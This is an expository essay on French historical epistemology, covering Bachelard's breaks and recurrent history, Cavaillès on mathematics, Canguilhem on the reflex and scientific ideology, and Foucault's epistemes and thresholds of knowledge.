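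The defence depends on the changes going in one direction. Bachelard called the history of science "the most irreversible of all the histories", and Canguilhem says that present science builds only provisionally but destroys for ever. It is reasonable to expect that phlogiston won't return, but Ehrlich's theory of antibodies did, which makes it a counterexample. Bachelard has a good answer to the seeming return of Newton's particles. He insists that the same word can stand for different concepts (a telephone is one thing to a subscriber and another to a mathematician studying the equations of the current), and Einstein's quanta are certainly not Newton's corpuscles. This answer doesn't help with Ehrlich if Silverstein is right that the later theory is substantially the same.

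Recurrent history is not a search for forerunners, though. Canguilhem quotes the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot on Jean Rey, a seventeenth-century doctor. Rey's admirers credited him, rather than Lavoisier, with discovering that metals combine with part of the air. Biot thought it wrong to accept an old author's claim as proven when everyone would reject it even as a hypothesis from a living author. Comte thought the positive stage was final, but Bachelard expected science to keep revising its basic concepts.

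### Cavaillès and the history of mathematics

Bachelard left mathematics out of his study of obstacles. He wrote that the history of mathematics has periods when nothing happens but no periods of error. This makes it hard to see how mathematics can have breaks, or even much of a history, since a theorem Euclid proved is still a theorem.

Jean Cavaillès (1903–1944), a philosopher of mathematics and a leader in the French Resistance, thought that mathematics was entirely historical. He wrote his last work, *On Logic and the Theory of Science*, in prison in 1942, before the Germans shot him. He ends it by calling for a philosophy of the concept in place of a philosophy of consciousness.

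In *Foucault's Archaeology*, Webb (2013) explains the demand through the disputes of the time about the foundations of mathematics. The Dutch mathematician Luitzen Brouwer held that mathematical objects are constructions of the mind. Cavaillès agreed that mathematicians construct their objects, but objected that Brouwer made the development of mathematics part of someone's flow of consciousness. He objected similarly to Husserl, who sought to ground logic in acts of consciousness. If those acts already follow logical norms, logic does not get its authority from them, and if they follow none, it is unclear why their results should bind anyone.

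David Hilbert's programme appealed more to Cavaillès, because Hilbert treated mathematics as a system of signs and rules that needed no support from the mind or from experience. But in 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and listable by a fixed procedure, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from it, so no such system can contain all of mathematics in advance. Cavaillès concluded that mathematics has no foundation outside its own development, in which mathematicians build each new object from earlier operations.

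Set theory, whose origins Cavaillès studied in a thesis of 1938, is a good example. Around 1870 Georg Cantor was working on trigonometric series, which are infinite sums of waves, and wanted to know whether two different series could add up to the same function. He proved that they could not, even if one ignores certain exceptional points, provided there are not too many of them. To make "not too many" precise, he took a set of points P and formed a new set P′ from the points that have infinitely many points of P arbitrarily close to them. If P consists of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, P′ contains only 0, and P″, formed from P′ in the same way, is empty. Cantor's proof works whenever the set of exceptional points leads to an empty set after a finite number of these steps.

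For some sets he never does. Cantor then took the points common to P′, P″ and all the later sets, called the result P^∞, and applied the operation again to get P^(∞+1). At first he used these symbols only to count steps. By 1883 he was treating them as numbers larger than any whole number.

Cantor had not set out to extend the idea of number, but the operation he was using led him to do so. Nobody could have predicted the extension from the state of mathematics in 1860. For Cavaillès, the history of mathematics consists of steps like this one, each impossible to foresee but necessary once somebody has taken it. Progress changes the old content as well as adding to it, since after Cantor "number" no longer meant quite what it had.

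"Necessary" is probably too strong a word, because the Berlin mathematician Leopold Kronecker knew Cantor's work and still rejected infinite numbers. But Cavaillès's history depends only on the weaker claim that a problem and the methods available for it restrict what can count as a solution, whoever is working on it. A historian can study these restrictions without knowing much about Cantor's state of mind.

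### Canguilhem on the reflex

Canguilhem (1904–1995), a philosopher who had also trained as a doctor, took over Bachelard's chair at the Sorbonne in 1955 and published a history of the concept of the reflex the same year. In a reflex, such as blinking when something comes near the eye, a stimulus travels inward along the nerves and returns as an involuntary movement. Many historians credited the idea to Descartes, which seemed natural because a reflex is automatic and Descartes had described animals as machines.

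Canguilhem examined Descartes's explanation of automatic movement. According to Descartes, when a flame touches the foot, it pulls a fine thread inside the nerve. The thread opens a pore in the brain, and a subtle fluid called animal spirits runs down to the muscles and moves the leg. The movement is automatic, but nothing is reflected, because the nerve transmits a tug to the brain and the fluid that flows out was already there. Descartes therefore had the phenomenon and a mechanical explanation of it, but lacked the concept of the reflex.

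Canguilhem found the concept in the work of Thomas Willis, an English doctor of the next generation. Willis compared the animal spirits to light and fire, and thought they made muscles contract by exploding like gunpowder inside them. Spirits that behave like light can travel inward from the skin and bounce back towards the muscles, and Willis called the result a reflected movement. Delaporte (2018), in *The Birth of the Clinic and the Sources of Archaeological History*, describes Willis's theory of the nerves as more imaginary than experimental. It was also much further from the physiology that later scientists accepted than Descartes's theory was.

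Canguilhem concluded that historians should follow concepts rather than theories. A concept picks out something to be explained, and it can pass between theories that contradict each other. Physiologists kept the concept of reflected movement long after they had abandoned the gunpowder theory. By the nineteenth century they explained reflexes mechanically, and some assumed that only a mechanist could have had the idea. In 1858 the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond credited Descartes with it. A historian who judges the past by present theories can easily make the same mistake.

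Canguilhem still wrote recurrent history, since he needed the modern concept to know what he was looking for. He said he wanted to restore the original vitality of elements of sanctioned history, but he found one of them in a seventeenth-century doctrine that Bachelard could have included in his collection of errors. As Delaporte notes, this changed Bachelard's periodization, in which everything before the late eighteenth century was prescientific.

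Canguilhem also gave a seminar on the value of mistakes in 1955–56. *Error, Truth, and Anxiety against Death* (O'Neill, 2024) traces a 1971 essay back to it. The seminar and the essay both contrast Descartes with Nietzsche. Descartes held that an error, such as seeing a stick in water as bent, is only a lack of knowledge. Canguilhem objected that truths would then lie in the ground like fossils until someone dug them up, and that a wrong idea could never contribute to a discovery. Nietzsche thought that life depends on error, but he could not give science a positive role. Canguilhem found neither view adequate and left the question open. The case of Willis helps explain why Descartes's view did not satisfy him.

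Canguilhem returned to the problem in "What Is a Scientific Ideology?" (1969) and in a 1977 book. He used the term *scientific ideology* for a body of doctrine that claims to explain far more than its methods allow and that, unlike superstition, imitates an established science. Herbert Spencer, for example, took from embryology the idea that development goes from the simple to the complex and made it a law for everything, including human societies.

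A scientific ideology may occupy a field before there is a science of it, and the science may then turn out to be about something else. Eighteenth-century writers on heredity, such as Pierre-Louis de Maupertuis, connected it with sexual reproduction, monsters and family lineage. Gregor Mendel ignored nearly all of this and counted the separate traits of hybrid peas. A historian who leaves out the ideology will make Mendel's work look like the answer to a question that people had been asking all along. Yet only someone who knows the later science can tell that the earlier doctrine claimed too much, so the historian still has to judge the past by present science. Canguilhem acknowledged that this idea was influenced by the Marxist philosopher Louis Althusser and by the younger Foucault, whom he had himself influenced.

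### What Foucault kept

Bachelard said little about how knowledge was organised before a break, beyond collecting its errors. Canguilhem quotes a 1962 remark by the philosopher Michel Serres about Foucault's book on madness. Serres proposed that the history of a mature science should cover the period from its break to the present, and that archaeology should study anything earlier.

Ribeiro (2017), in *Descaminhos arqueológicos da descontinuidade e da recorrência em Foucault*, reports that Foucault acknowledged drawing two ideas from Bachelard, discontinuity in the history of science and the idea that reason works on itself while it constitutes its objects. But Foucault used discontinuity in his own way. Webb observes that Bachelard's break is fairly sharp, whereas for Foucault a break may require several separate changes to form a pattern.

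Foucault also did without a founding subject, a mind whose acts give knowledge its meaning and unity. In an essay on Canguilhem first published in 1978, he divided French philosophy into a philosophy of experience, meaning and the subject, represented by Sartre and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, and a philosophy of knowledge, rationality and the concept. He put Cavaillès, Bachelard, Canguilhem and Alexandre Koyré, a historian of early modern physics, in the second group. This division makes the tradition look more unified than it was. Bianco (2020), in *Georges Canguilhem*, calls the "philosophy of the concept" a phantom, and in the same journal issue Jean-François Braunstein rejects the idea of a straight line from Bachelard through Canguilhem to Foucault.

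Webb thinks the debt extends to the historical a priori. Mathematicians developed non-Euclidean geometries in the nineteenth century without expecting to apply them to the physical world, and Einstein later used one for his theory of gravity. Bachelard inferred that the conditions of scientific experience lie in mathematics, where people can change them, rather than in the fixed structure of the mind, where Kant had placed them. This is close to Foucault's idea of conditions that belong to a particular period. Peters traces the historical a priori to Husserl instead, but the two accounts are compatible if Foucault took the phrase from one source and much of its meaning from the other.

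Foucault did not accept present science as the norm. His history of medicine, *The Birth of the Clinic* (1963), opens with two descriptions of patients. In the eighteenth century, Pierre Pomme treated a woman for hysteria with long baths and reported that membranes like wet parchment peeled away inside her. In the 1820s, Antoine Laurent Bayle described the damaged membranes of a diseased brain much as a pathologist would now. Delaporte points out that a follower of Bachelard could treat Pomme's text as an obstacle and Bayle's as an objective description. Foucault refuses to read them this way, and denies that doctors simply gave up their fantasies and began to look at what was there. Some evidence supports him. Bachelard expected science to move from images towards measurement, but the anatomist Johann Friedrich Meckel was already weighing brain matter in the eighteenth century, while the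 later and more modern Bayle described what he saw.

Commentators disagree about whether Foucault gave up the norm completely. The Brazilian philosopher Roberto Machado argued in 1981 that he did, because archaeology sets aside the question of whether a body of knowledge is scientific and so does not need recurrence. Ribeiro replies that Foucault modified recurrence without abandoning it. In the essay on Canguilhem, Foucault wrote that historians of science cannot take truth for granted but still need the opposition between true and false. His shorter works from around 1970, including one on Cuvier's place in the history of biology, do not clearly separate archaeology from epistemology.

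The essay is weak evidence about *The Order of Things*, since Foucault was describing someone else's method twelve years after the book. Machado seems partly right about the 1966 book, in that Foucault does not judge Linnaeus by what later botanists kept of his work. But Foucault still relied on present science in choosing what to study. He compared natural history, the analysis of wealth and general grammar, whose places biology, economics and linguistics have since taken, and someone who had never heard of these three sciences would have had little reason to compare their predecessors.

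## The Order of Things: three epistemes and two breaks

Foucault argues in *The Order of Things* that European writing about living things, wealth and words changed together around 1650 and again around 1800. In outline, his three epistemes look like this:

| | Renaissance (to about 1650) | Classical age (about 1650–1800) | Modern age (from about 1800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of knowledge | Resemblance | Representation, set out in tables | Life, labour and language, each with its own history |
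| Living things | Marks that reveal hidden likenesses | Visible parts that naturalists compare | Functions that keep an organism alive |
| Wealth | Metal that is precious in itself | Money that stands for goods | Labour that goes into production |
| Words | Signs that belong to things | Signs that put a thought in order | Grammatical forms that change by their own laws |

The dates are approximate. Foucault dates the start of the Classical sciences to around 1660, with Claude Lancelot on grammar, John Ray on plants and William Petty on wealth, and their end to between 1800 and 1810, with Franz Bopp, Georges Cuvier and David Ricardo. The end dates are slightly early, since Bopp's first book came out in 1816 and Ricardo's *Principles* in 1817. Foucault grants that any line a historian draws may be an arbitrary cut through something that never stops moving, but he proposes to accept the breaks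 for the time being, wherever they appear in the texts.

### Resemblance and its signs

Until the end of the sixteenth century, according to Foucault, people learned about a thing by finding out what it resembled. He describes four main kinds of resemblance. *Convenientia* is the likeness that things acquire by being next to each other, as when moss grows on a shell or the soul takes on the movements of the body. *Aemulatio*, or emulation, is likeness at a distance, like a reflection. The eyes light up a face as the sun and moon light up the sky. *Analogy* is a likeness between relations, so that plants stand to the earth as stars stand to the sky. *Sympathy* draws things together and makes them alike, sending roots towards water and turning the sunflower to the sun. Its opposite, antipathy, keeps everything from merging into one. People said, for example, that the olive and the vine hate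 the cabbage.

Most of these resemblances are hidden, but God had marked them with visible signs called *signatures*. The seeds of aconite are small dark globes in white skins, and look rather like eyes behind their lids. A physician could conclude that the plant was good for diseases of the eye. In the same way, the rind of a walnut would heal wounds to the skull, and the kernel, which looks like a brain, would help with troubles inside the head. (Aconite is in fact extremely poisonous.)

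The seed's likeness to an eye is a sign of another likeness, the hidden sympathy between the plant and the eye. A scholar who interpreted one resemblance therefore arrived at another, which needed its own sign. Foucault calls this kind of knowledge both overfull and very poor, because there was always more to find, but always of the same kind. The idea that a human being is a small copy of the universe limited the search. In Foucault's view, scholars needed this idea because the search would otherwise have been endless, and believing it was not their reason for looking for analogies.

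Magic and book learning had equal standing in this episteme. The Swiss physician Paracelsus asked how snakes could understand the Greek word *Osy*, which made them lie still, and he reported that the word worked just as well written on parchment. Foucault thinks magic and learning formed a single kind of knowledge, though a modern reader will probably see superstition mixed in with real learning. If words belong to things in the same way as the marks on the aconite seed, then someone who studies an ancient author, examines a plant or casts a spell is using the same kind of sign.

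The naturalist Pierre Belon drew a human skeleton beside a bird's and matched them bone by bone. Foucault considers this no more scientific than Ulisse Aldrovandi's comparison of the lower parts of the body with hell, because both men were looking for analogies between human beings and everything else. A historian of scientific progress would call Belon's drawing early comparative anatomy. Foucault may well be right about what led Belon to make it, but many of Belon's matches have lasted because birds and people do have corresponding bones. Aldrovandi's comparison has no such basis, so the two are equal only if one sets aside whether they are true.

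### From likeness to order

René Descartes began his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind* by complaining that when people notice a resemblance between two things, they tend to treat them as alike even in respects where they differ. He accepted only two forms of comparison, measurement and order. To measure things, one divides them into equal units. To order them, one starts with the simplest and moves by the smallest possible steps to the more complex. Order is the more general of the two, because measured quantities can also be put in a series.

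Foucault disagrees with historians who define Classical science as an attempt to make nature mechanical and calculable. That definition fits astronomy and part of physics, but grammarians, naturalists and writers on wealth calculated very little. They all aimed to set things out in a table of identities and differences, which does not require numbers. He uses the word *mathesis* for the general science of order and *taxinomia* for the part of it that deals with things too complex for algebra, such as plants.

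Classical writers also thought of signs in a new way, as representations that stood for other representations. A *representation* is anything present to the mind, such as a perception or an idea. A sign was no longer part of the thing itself, as the signature had been part of the aconite. People could therefore choose their signs and improve them when a different set would make the order of things easier to see.

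The change is noticeable in books about animals. Aldrovandi described an animal's anatomy along with the ways to catch it, its meaning in allegories, the legends about it and the best way to cook it. In 1657 John Jonston published a natural history of quadrupeds that left out most of the stories. Historians say Jonston knew hardly more about animals than Aldrovandi had half a century earlier. Foucault replies that Jonston knew a great deal less, and that natural history began with what he omitted. A history of discoveries would miss this change, but the example is less tidy than Foucault needs, because Jonston's headings for the horse still include its sympathies and antipathies.

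### A plant in four variables

Linnaeus described a plant's root, stem, leaves, flowers and fruit by their number, form, proportion and situation. A botanist describing aconite in this way would count the flower's five petal-like parts and note that the top one is shaped like a hood. He would record many stamens and a few pistils, their size in relation to the other organs, and their position in the flower. Somebody who had never seen the plant could recognise it from this description. The botanist would leave out the seed's likeness to an eye, except perhaps as a convenient way of indicating its shape.

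A complete description still does not classify anything, because it applies to only one kind of plant. Linnaeus therefore chose the organs of reproduction as the *character*, the set of features he would use to compare all plants, and ignored differences in other parts. He calculated that 38 such organs, with four variables each, would give 5,776 configurations, which was enough to define the genera. He also imagined a printed page that imitated the plant, with a paragraph for each part in order from root to flower, and smaller type for the parts of parts.

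To arrive at such descriptions, naturalists had to exclude hearsay, as well as taste and smell, which vary too much from one person to another. They also made little use of colour. Foucault remarks that a blind man in the eighteenth century could be a geometer but not a naturalist. Naturalists used the microscope mainly to find out how plants and animals pass their visible form to their offspring, so even this instrument did not take them far beyond the visible surface. Above all, they left out what organs do inside the body.

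Foucault uses this last omission to explain why botany did so well. He argues that because a plant's organs are mostly on the outside and an animal's are mostly inside, a method that relied on visible parts was bound to produce more knowledge of plants. This reverses historians' usual explanation, that people classified plants because they had become interested in botany.

He also uses it to explain his remark that in the eighteenth century "life itself did not exist". Biology did not exist, in his view, because naturalists had no concept of life as a distinct kind of object that needed its own science. They recognised living beings, but being alive was only one of the features they might use to classify things. Authors could also choose where to set the boundary of life. Pierre-Louis de Maupertuis defined life by the power of particles to move and attract one another, so even the simplest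 matter had it. Linnaeus's much stricter definition required birth, nutrition, ageing, internal movement of fluids, disease and death, among other things. The choice mattered little, because minerals, plants and animals all had places in the same table.

The remark is reasonable as a description of natural history but much less convincing for the eighteenth century as a whole, because physicians were then studying circulation and respiration, and Foucault leaves their work out of the comparison.

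### Cuvier and the inside of the animal

Foucault pictures Cuvier smashing the glass jars at the natural history museum in Paris, where he worked, and dissecting the animals inside. Earlier naturalists had also dissected animals, but Cuvier gave internal anatomy a new role in classification.

Gills and lungs, for example, look quite different, sit in different places, and have almost nothing in common by Linnaeus's four variables. Cuvier could group them because animals use both to breathe. He could also explain that certain features occur together because the parts depend on one another and the animal could not live without the combination. An animal that lives on meat needs teeth that can cut it, limbs that can seize prey, and a gut that can digest flesh. A naturalist who compared only external features could record that such teeth and claws often occur in the same animal, but could not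 explain why.

Naturalists continued to classify living things, but on a different basis. A Classical naturalist could define invertebrates by their lack of a backbone, whereas Cuvier also defined them by how they breathe and how their blood circulates. Visible features became evidence of a mostly hidden organisation. In Foucault's formula, quoted by Peters, the governing principle changed from "the possibilities of being" to "the conditions of life".

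Foucault holds that Cuvier did more than Jean-Baptiste Lamarck to make a theory of evolution thinkable, even though Cuvier believed that species were fixed and Lamarck believed that they changed. Foucault argues that Lamarck still saw living things as a continuous series, along which species could move. Cuvier divided animals into four branches with separate plans, and no series of small steps connected them. Each kind of organism had to meet its own conditions of existence in its surroundings and could die out if it no longer did. Living things could therefore have a history that depended on how they lived, which was impossible when they were treated as places in a table.

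The argument depends on how one reads eighteenth-century writers on changing species. Charles Bonnet thought that all living things were slowly rising towards perfection while keeping the same order. Monkeys would one day produce Newtons, and oysters would reach the present position of birds and quadrupeds. Benoît de Maillet wrote that fish turned into birds when the waters fell. Foucault comments that time, in such theories, only moves the whole table or fills its squares one by one. A change in the air or water is the occasion for a new feature, but it does not act on an organ through its function. He concludes that there was not "even the suspicion of an evolutionism" in Classical thought.

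This works well for Bonnet but less well for Maupertuis, who wrote in 1754 that chance deviations produce new kinds of animals. In his account, forms that cannot survive die out, and the others pass their traits on to their offspring. Foucault answers that the deviations merely run through variations that were possible from the start. Maupertuis lacked Cuvier's concept of an organism, but he was closer to Darwin than Foucault allows. Balibar (2015), in *Quasi-Transcendentals*, notes that it is paradoxical to root evolutionary ideas in arguments for fixed species. He thinks Foucault's case is open to objection but cannot simply be dismissed.

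### Words and wealth before and after 1800

Classical grammarians also wanted to put thoughts in order. A person who looks at a rose sees its brightness and the flower together, but has to mention one before the other. General grammar studied how languages spread out in a sequence what the mind has all at once. The *Encyclopédie* therefore attributes the difficulty of translating foreign languages more to differences in word order than to differences in the words themselves. The grammarians also held that every sentence contains the verb "to be", openly or not, so that "I sing" means "I am singing". The verb affirms a connection between two ideas, and the names identify those ideas.

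Classical writers on wealth treated money in a similar way. In the sixteenth century, Foucault argues, a coin could measure the value of other things because its metal was precious. Seventeenth-century writers reversed this and said that gold is precious because it serves as money. Gold suited that use because it was hard, durable and easy to divide. But things got their value from people's needs and desires, and coins only represented that value. Any goods could now have a price in coin, just as any plant could have a character and any idea a name. Linnaeus himself called the name of a genus "the official currency of our botanical republic". Foucault admits that the change was slower for money than for plants or words, because it also involved banks, taxes and laws.

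Adam Smith had used labour to measure what things are worth in exchange. For Ricardo, the labour needed to produce a thing is the source of its value, before it is taken to market. The difference is clearest in the theory of rent. The Physiocrats, a group of French economists around François Quesnay, thought that landowners receive rent because nature is generous, so that a farmer who sows one grain reaps a whole ear. Ricardo explained rent by the shortage of good land.

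Suppose that ten workers can grow 200 bushels of wheat a year on the best land and 120 on poor land. While the population is small, farmers use only the best land, and a bushel takes a twentieth of a worker's year to grow. When they have to farm the poor land as well, a bushel grown there takes a twelfth of a worker's year, and wheat has to sell at a price that covers the extra labor. The owner of the best land can then charge the difference of 80 bushels as rent. Wages must also rise so that workers can still buy food, and profits fall. Ricardo expected growth to stop eventually. His forecast depends on the order in which things happen, so nobody could get it from a table in which goods represent one another.

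Bopp changed the study of language in a similar way by comparing grammatical endings. "He is" is *asti* in Sanskrit, *esti* in Greek and *est* in Latin, and the other forms of the verb also correspond. A Classical grammarian would have been most interested in a word's root and what it first named. An ending such as *-ti* does not name anything, but endings change in regular ways and show which languages share an origin. According to Peters, Foucault concludes that grammar now expressed a history of the language itself, beyond what speakers intend and what words refer to.

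Foucault dates the start of the second break to about 1775, with Smith, the botanist Antoine-Laurent de Jussieu, the first philologists and Lamarck. In a passage that Balibar quotes, he calls what they did "a minuscule but absolutely essential displacement". They still compared and classified representations, but they began to look outside the representations for what connected them. Cuvier, Ricardo and Bopp then found these connections in life, labour and language. Scientists cannot observe these three directly, so they infer them from particular organisms, prices or verb forms.

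### How opposed doctrines can share an episteme

An obvious objection is that scientists in all these periods disagreed with each other. Balibar thinks most readers have overlooked Foucault's answer. Foucault calls the place where doctrines divide a *point of heresy*. He uses the phrase only three times, but often describes the same thing in other words. *Hairesis* is Greek for "choice", and early theologians applied the word to people who accepted only one side of a dogma, for example that Christ was divine but not human. A heretic in this sense has a lot in common with the orthodox. Balibar concludes that a point of heresy is a choice that an episteme makes both possible and unavoidable.

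For example, Linnaeus picked out a few organs in advance and compared plants only by these. The botanist Michel Adanson instead described one species completely, then only the differences in the next, and so on until the natural families emerged. Naturalists argued about these methods for decades, but both sides thought that to identify a plant is to say how it differs from all the others. In the sixteenth century, Belon had instead recognised a kind of bird by a mark of its own, such as hunting at night, and could have done so even if no other birds had existed.

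The dispute about money was more heated. The Scottish financier John Law wanted to issue paper money backed by land, though his French scheme, which collapsed in 1720, relied on a trading company instead. His opponents wanted coins whose metal was worth their face value. Foucault says both sides agreed that money is a pledge, a token that its owner can later exchange for goods of the same value. They disagreed only about what should guarantee the pledge, which explains why the collapse of Law's scheme did not settle the theoretical question. However, the economist Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, one of Law's critics, denied that money is a sign and called it merchandise, so Foucault has to maintain that Turgot shared a definition he seems to reject.

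Foucault also finds the same choice in different fields. Quesnay explained value starting from the surplus that land yields, while Étienne Bonnot de Condillac started from what people want. Foucault compares Quesnay to grammarians who trace language back to its first roots, and Condillac to those who begin with the sentence. Balibar considers such parallels important because they would show that the fields share problems as well as a period. This parallel is rather loose, though, because roots and harvests are alike in coming first, which is true of many other things.

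Foucault's most provocative use of the idea is his denial that Karl Marx broke with the economics of his time. Ricardo expected production to reach a limit and stay there, while Marx expected the workers, whom the same process was depriving of the fruits of their labour, to overthrow the system. But both derived the future of society from labour, scarcity and the history of production, which no Classical author could have done. Foucault therefore says that Marxism exists in nineteenth-century thought "like a fish in water". This gave French Marxists reason to object in 1966, especially as the philosopher Louis Althusser was then arguing that Marx had made such a break.

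The argument about common ground is fairly strong, since Marx did take over much of Ricardo's theory of value. But it doesn't follow that the controversy was a storm "in a children's paddling pool", as Foucault goes on to call it. Two doctrines can share premises and still differ about something important, as the heresies show. Balibar, who calls the passage "very nasty", also points out that this disagreement, unlike the one about Linnaeus, concerns what history and human beings are. It therefore takes the two sides to the limits of their episteme rather than to a choice within one of its sciences.

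### From the texts to an episteme

It is still unclear how a historian could discover an episteme. In 1966 Foucault often writes as if the episteme came first and the sciences were its effects. He calls the new sciences of the nineteenth century, and even the appearance of literature, signs of a deeper rupture. Peters objects that this is circular, because a historian will see these changes as effects of one event only after assuming that the event happened. Literature is a particularly puzzling example, because Foucault had already called *Don Quixote*, published in the early seventeenth century, the first modern work of literature.

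Peters reconstructs a better procedure with three steps. The historian begins with the texts of one field, including those that contradict each other. The second step is to work out what the writers must have had in common to be able to disagree about the same subject. This common ground is the field's historical a priori. In natural history, naturalists studied the visible surface, described it by the four variables, and assumed that every individual has a place next to others in a table. The last step is to compare this result with the historical a priori of grammar and that of the analysis of wealth. The episteme consists of the relations between the three.

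Commentators who equate the episteme with the historical a priori leave out the middle step. On their reading, the historian has to go straight from scattered texts to the foundation of a whole period, and it is hard to see what evidence could count for or against the result. Peters's version is easier to test. A historian can check whether eighteenth-century naturalists shared those three assumptions without making any claim about how the period thought about money. Whether other fields had similar assumptions is a separate question, and they may not have.

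On this reading, the second break consists of three separate changes that happened at about the same time. In each field, people turned from visible surfaces to something hidden. Peters compares this with Thomas Kuhn's argument that single sciences sometimes replace one framework with another. If Kuhn had found several sciences doing this together and in similar ways, he too might have suspected a larger change.

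Peters bases his reconstruction mainly on Foucault's 1969 definition of the episteme. He thinks Foucault probably worked in this order, although the 1966 book does not present its results that way. He concedes that it remains unclear exactly how Foucault identified a field's assumptions. So a historian could use the reconstruction to support Foucault's claims, but it cannot show that Foucault himself had enough support for them. It also leaves open what an episteme is and whether it can cause anything.

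### Why "man" is recent

Foucault writes in his preface that man is "a figure not yet two centuries old". He uses "man" in a narrow sense, to mean a being who is both an object of knowledge and the one whose nature makes knowledge possible. Renaissance scholars put the human body at the centre of their analogies, and eighteenth-century philosophers often wrote about human nature, but neither group had this concept of man.

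He illustrates its absence with Diego Velázquez's 1656 painting *Las Meninas*. The painter stands at a large canvas and looks out at his models, the king and queen, whom the viewer sees only as a small reflection in a mirror at the back. The painting contains nearly everything that belongs to representation, including images, a painter and people looking. But the models, the real painter and the viewer would all stand in front of the picture, outside it. Foucault takes this as an image of Classical knowledge, in which a naturalist could include human beings in his table of animals without having to explain how he was able to make the table.

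After 1800 this became a problem. If knowledge depends on life, labour and language, the people who have it depend on them too. They think with a body they did not design, work to satisfy needs they did not choose, and speak a language older than any of its speakers. Biologists, economists and philologists can study all this as a set of facts, yet the same facts both limit what anyone can know and make knowledge possible. Foucault calls a being in this double position an "empirical-transcendental doublet". "Transcendental" is Kant's word for what concerns the conditions of knowledge. Balibar stresses that, in Foucault's account, Kant's philosophy expressed the new situation most clearly, even though Kant did not recognise its historical conditions.

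The human sciences, such as psychology and sociology, study this double being. They depend on a conception of man that Classical knowledge had no use for, so Foucault doubts that they are simply a late addition to the natural sciences that people could have started earlier. He also expects this conception of man to disappear when knowledge takes a new form, though he does not say what that form would be.

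## The Archaeology of Knowledge: thresholds and three kinds of history of science

In *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969), Foucault tried to correct the impression that an episteme is just the spirit of an age. Readers of *The Order of Things* could easily get that impression, especially since he had written that a culture has only one episteme at a time. He kept the word but changed its meaning, and he put more emphasis on how each field of knowledge has its own chronology.

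Part of *The Archaeology of Knowledge* began as a reply to the Cercle d'épistémologie, a group around Louis Althusser at the École Normale Supérieure. According to Kingston University's *Synopsis of Michel Foucault, 'Réponse au Cercle d'épistémologie'*, Althusser believed that *The Order of Things* would help provide a general theory of ideology. The group had adopted Bachelard's account of how a science breaks with its past, so Foucault needed to explain how archaeology differed from it.

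### Knowledge without a science

Archaeology describes *discursive formations*, sets of statements whose objects, concepts and speakers follow from the same rules. In his reply to the group, Foucault concluded that only these rules, which let unlike statements appear side by side, hold a formation together. He had considered simpler definitions, such as a shared object or style, and given them up. A shared object cannot unite statements about madness, since what counts as madness depends on what doctors and judges say about it. The statements of nineteenth-century clinical medicine do not share a style either. Doctors seemed at first to be writing nothing but descriptions, but they also issued political prescriptions, made economic decisions and drew up plans for teaching.

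Psychiatry, for example, became a discipline early in the nineteenth century, with its own methods and its own place in medicine. Foucault found no such discipline in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when doctors discussed mania and melancholy as part of their work on fevers, humours or the brain. But people did speak about madness in a regular way, in police regulations, literature, casuistry (the study of difficult cases of conscience) and schemes for putting the poor to work. Foucault counts all this as one discursive formation, although no discipline corresponded to it.

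He also denies that a discursive formation is an early version of a later science. While Classical naturalists were classifying plants and animals, other writers were studying reflexes, germs and the growth of organisms, and biologists later drew on all of this work. Foucault had left these other studies out of *The Order of Things*. He now argues that natural history was a separate practice, so solid and independent that it prevented a unified science of life from forming. This claim is more modest than his earlier remark that in the eighteenth century "life itself did not exist", because it concerns only natural history, not everything people then knew about living things.

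In the 1969 book, *savoir* is the set of objects, concepts and ways of speaking that such a practice forms. A science would need them, but they may never lead to one. They also appear outside scholarly writing. In *D'Alembert's Dream*, for instance, Denis Diderot speculated about how species develop. The dialogue does not meet the scientific standards of the natural history of its day, but Foucault would include it in the same *savoir* if Diderot's statements follow the same rules as those of Linnaeus or Buffon.

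### Four thresholds

A *threshold* is a point at which a discursive formation gains a new status, and Foucault distinguishes four. A practice crosses the threshold of *positivity* when a single system of rules begins to govern its statements, and again whenever that system changes. It crosses the threshold of *epistemologization* when practitioners claim, successfully or not, that some of its statements set standards of verification and coherence, and these statements begin to dominate the rest as a model, a criticism or a test. At the threshold of *scientificity*, the statements also meet formal criteria, including laws for constructing propositions. At the threshold of *formalization*, scientists can state the axioms they need, the elements they use and the steps they allow, and can build the science from these.

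Economics is the most complicated of his examples. He places its threshold of positivity in the seventeenth century, around the time of mercantilism, the theory and practice of enriching a state through foreign trade and stocks of precious metal. He dates its epistemologization to the very end of that century or the start of the next, with John Locke and Richard Cantillon. In the nineteenth century, Ricardo brought both a new positivity and a new epistemologization, which Antoine Augustin Cournot and William Stanley Jevons later modified. Foucault doesn't say that Cournot and Jevons took economics over the threshold of formalization, though they both put economic theory into mathematical form, which might suggest it.

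In 1966 Foucault had summarised the usual history of economics. In that account, moral worries about fair prices and interest first held the science back, and then people, especially the mercantilists, confused money with wealth. Eighteenth-century writers cleared up one point after another, such as why useless diamonds cost more than water, which everyone needs. Finally Smith, Ricardo and Jean-Baptiste Say gave economics its proper subject. This history has only one dividing line, the point at which economics became a science. In his 1969 chronology, Foucault places the mercantilists at the beginning of the field's positivity, whatever mistakes they made about money.

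Foucault also changed his mind somewhat about Marx. In 1966 he denied that Marx had broken with the economics of his time. Three years later he wrote that Marx revealed "an entirely new discursive practice on the basis of political economy". The two statements are compatible if Marx kept Ricardo's economics and used it to do something else, but Foucault gives Marx much more credit in the later one.

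Other fields crossed the thresholds differently. People spoke about madness according to settled rules long before 1800, but this practice reached epistemologization only at the beginning of the nineteenth century, with Philippe Pinel, Johann Heinroth and Étienne Esquirol. Cuvier brought both a new positivity and a new scientificity to the study of living things. The theory of evolution later introduced another kind of scientificity without changing Cuvier's positivity. For Foucault, a field can therefore acquire a new standard of what is scientific while people go on forming its objects and concepts by the same rules. In a history of discoveries, Darwin's work is a greater change than Cuvier's, and most biologists would consider it so.

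In Foucault's view, clinical medicine never became a science. Doctors worked with a loosely organised mass of observations, uncontrolled trials, treatments and hospital regulations. Yet during the nineteenth century they established close relations with the sciences of physiology, chemistry and microbiology, and clinical medicine gave rise to morbid anatomy, the study of diseased organs. Claude Bernard's experiments and Louis Pasteur's microbiology then changed what counted as scientific in morbid anatomy and physiology, but doctors could continue practising clinical medicine much as before.

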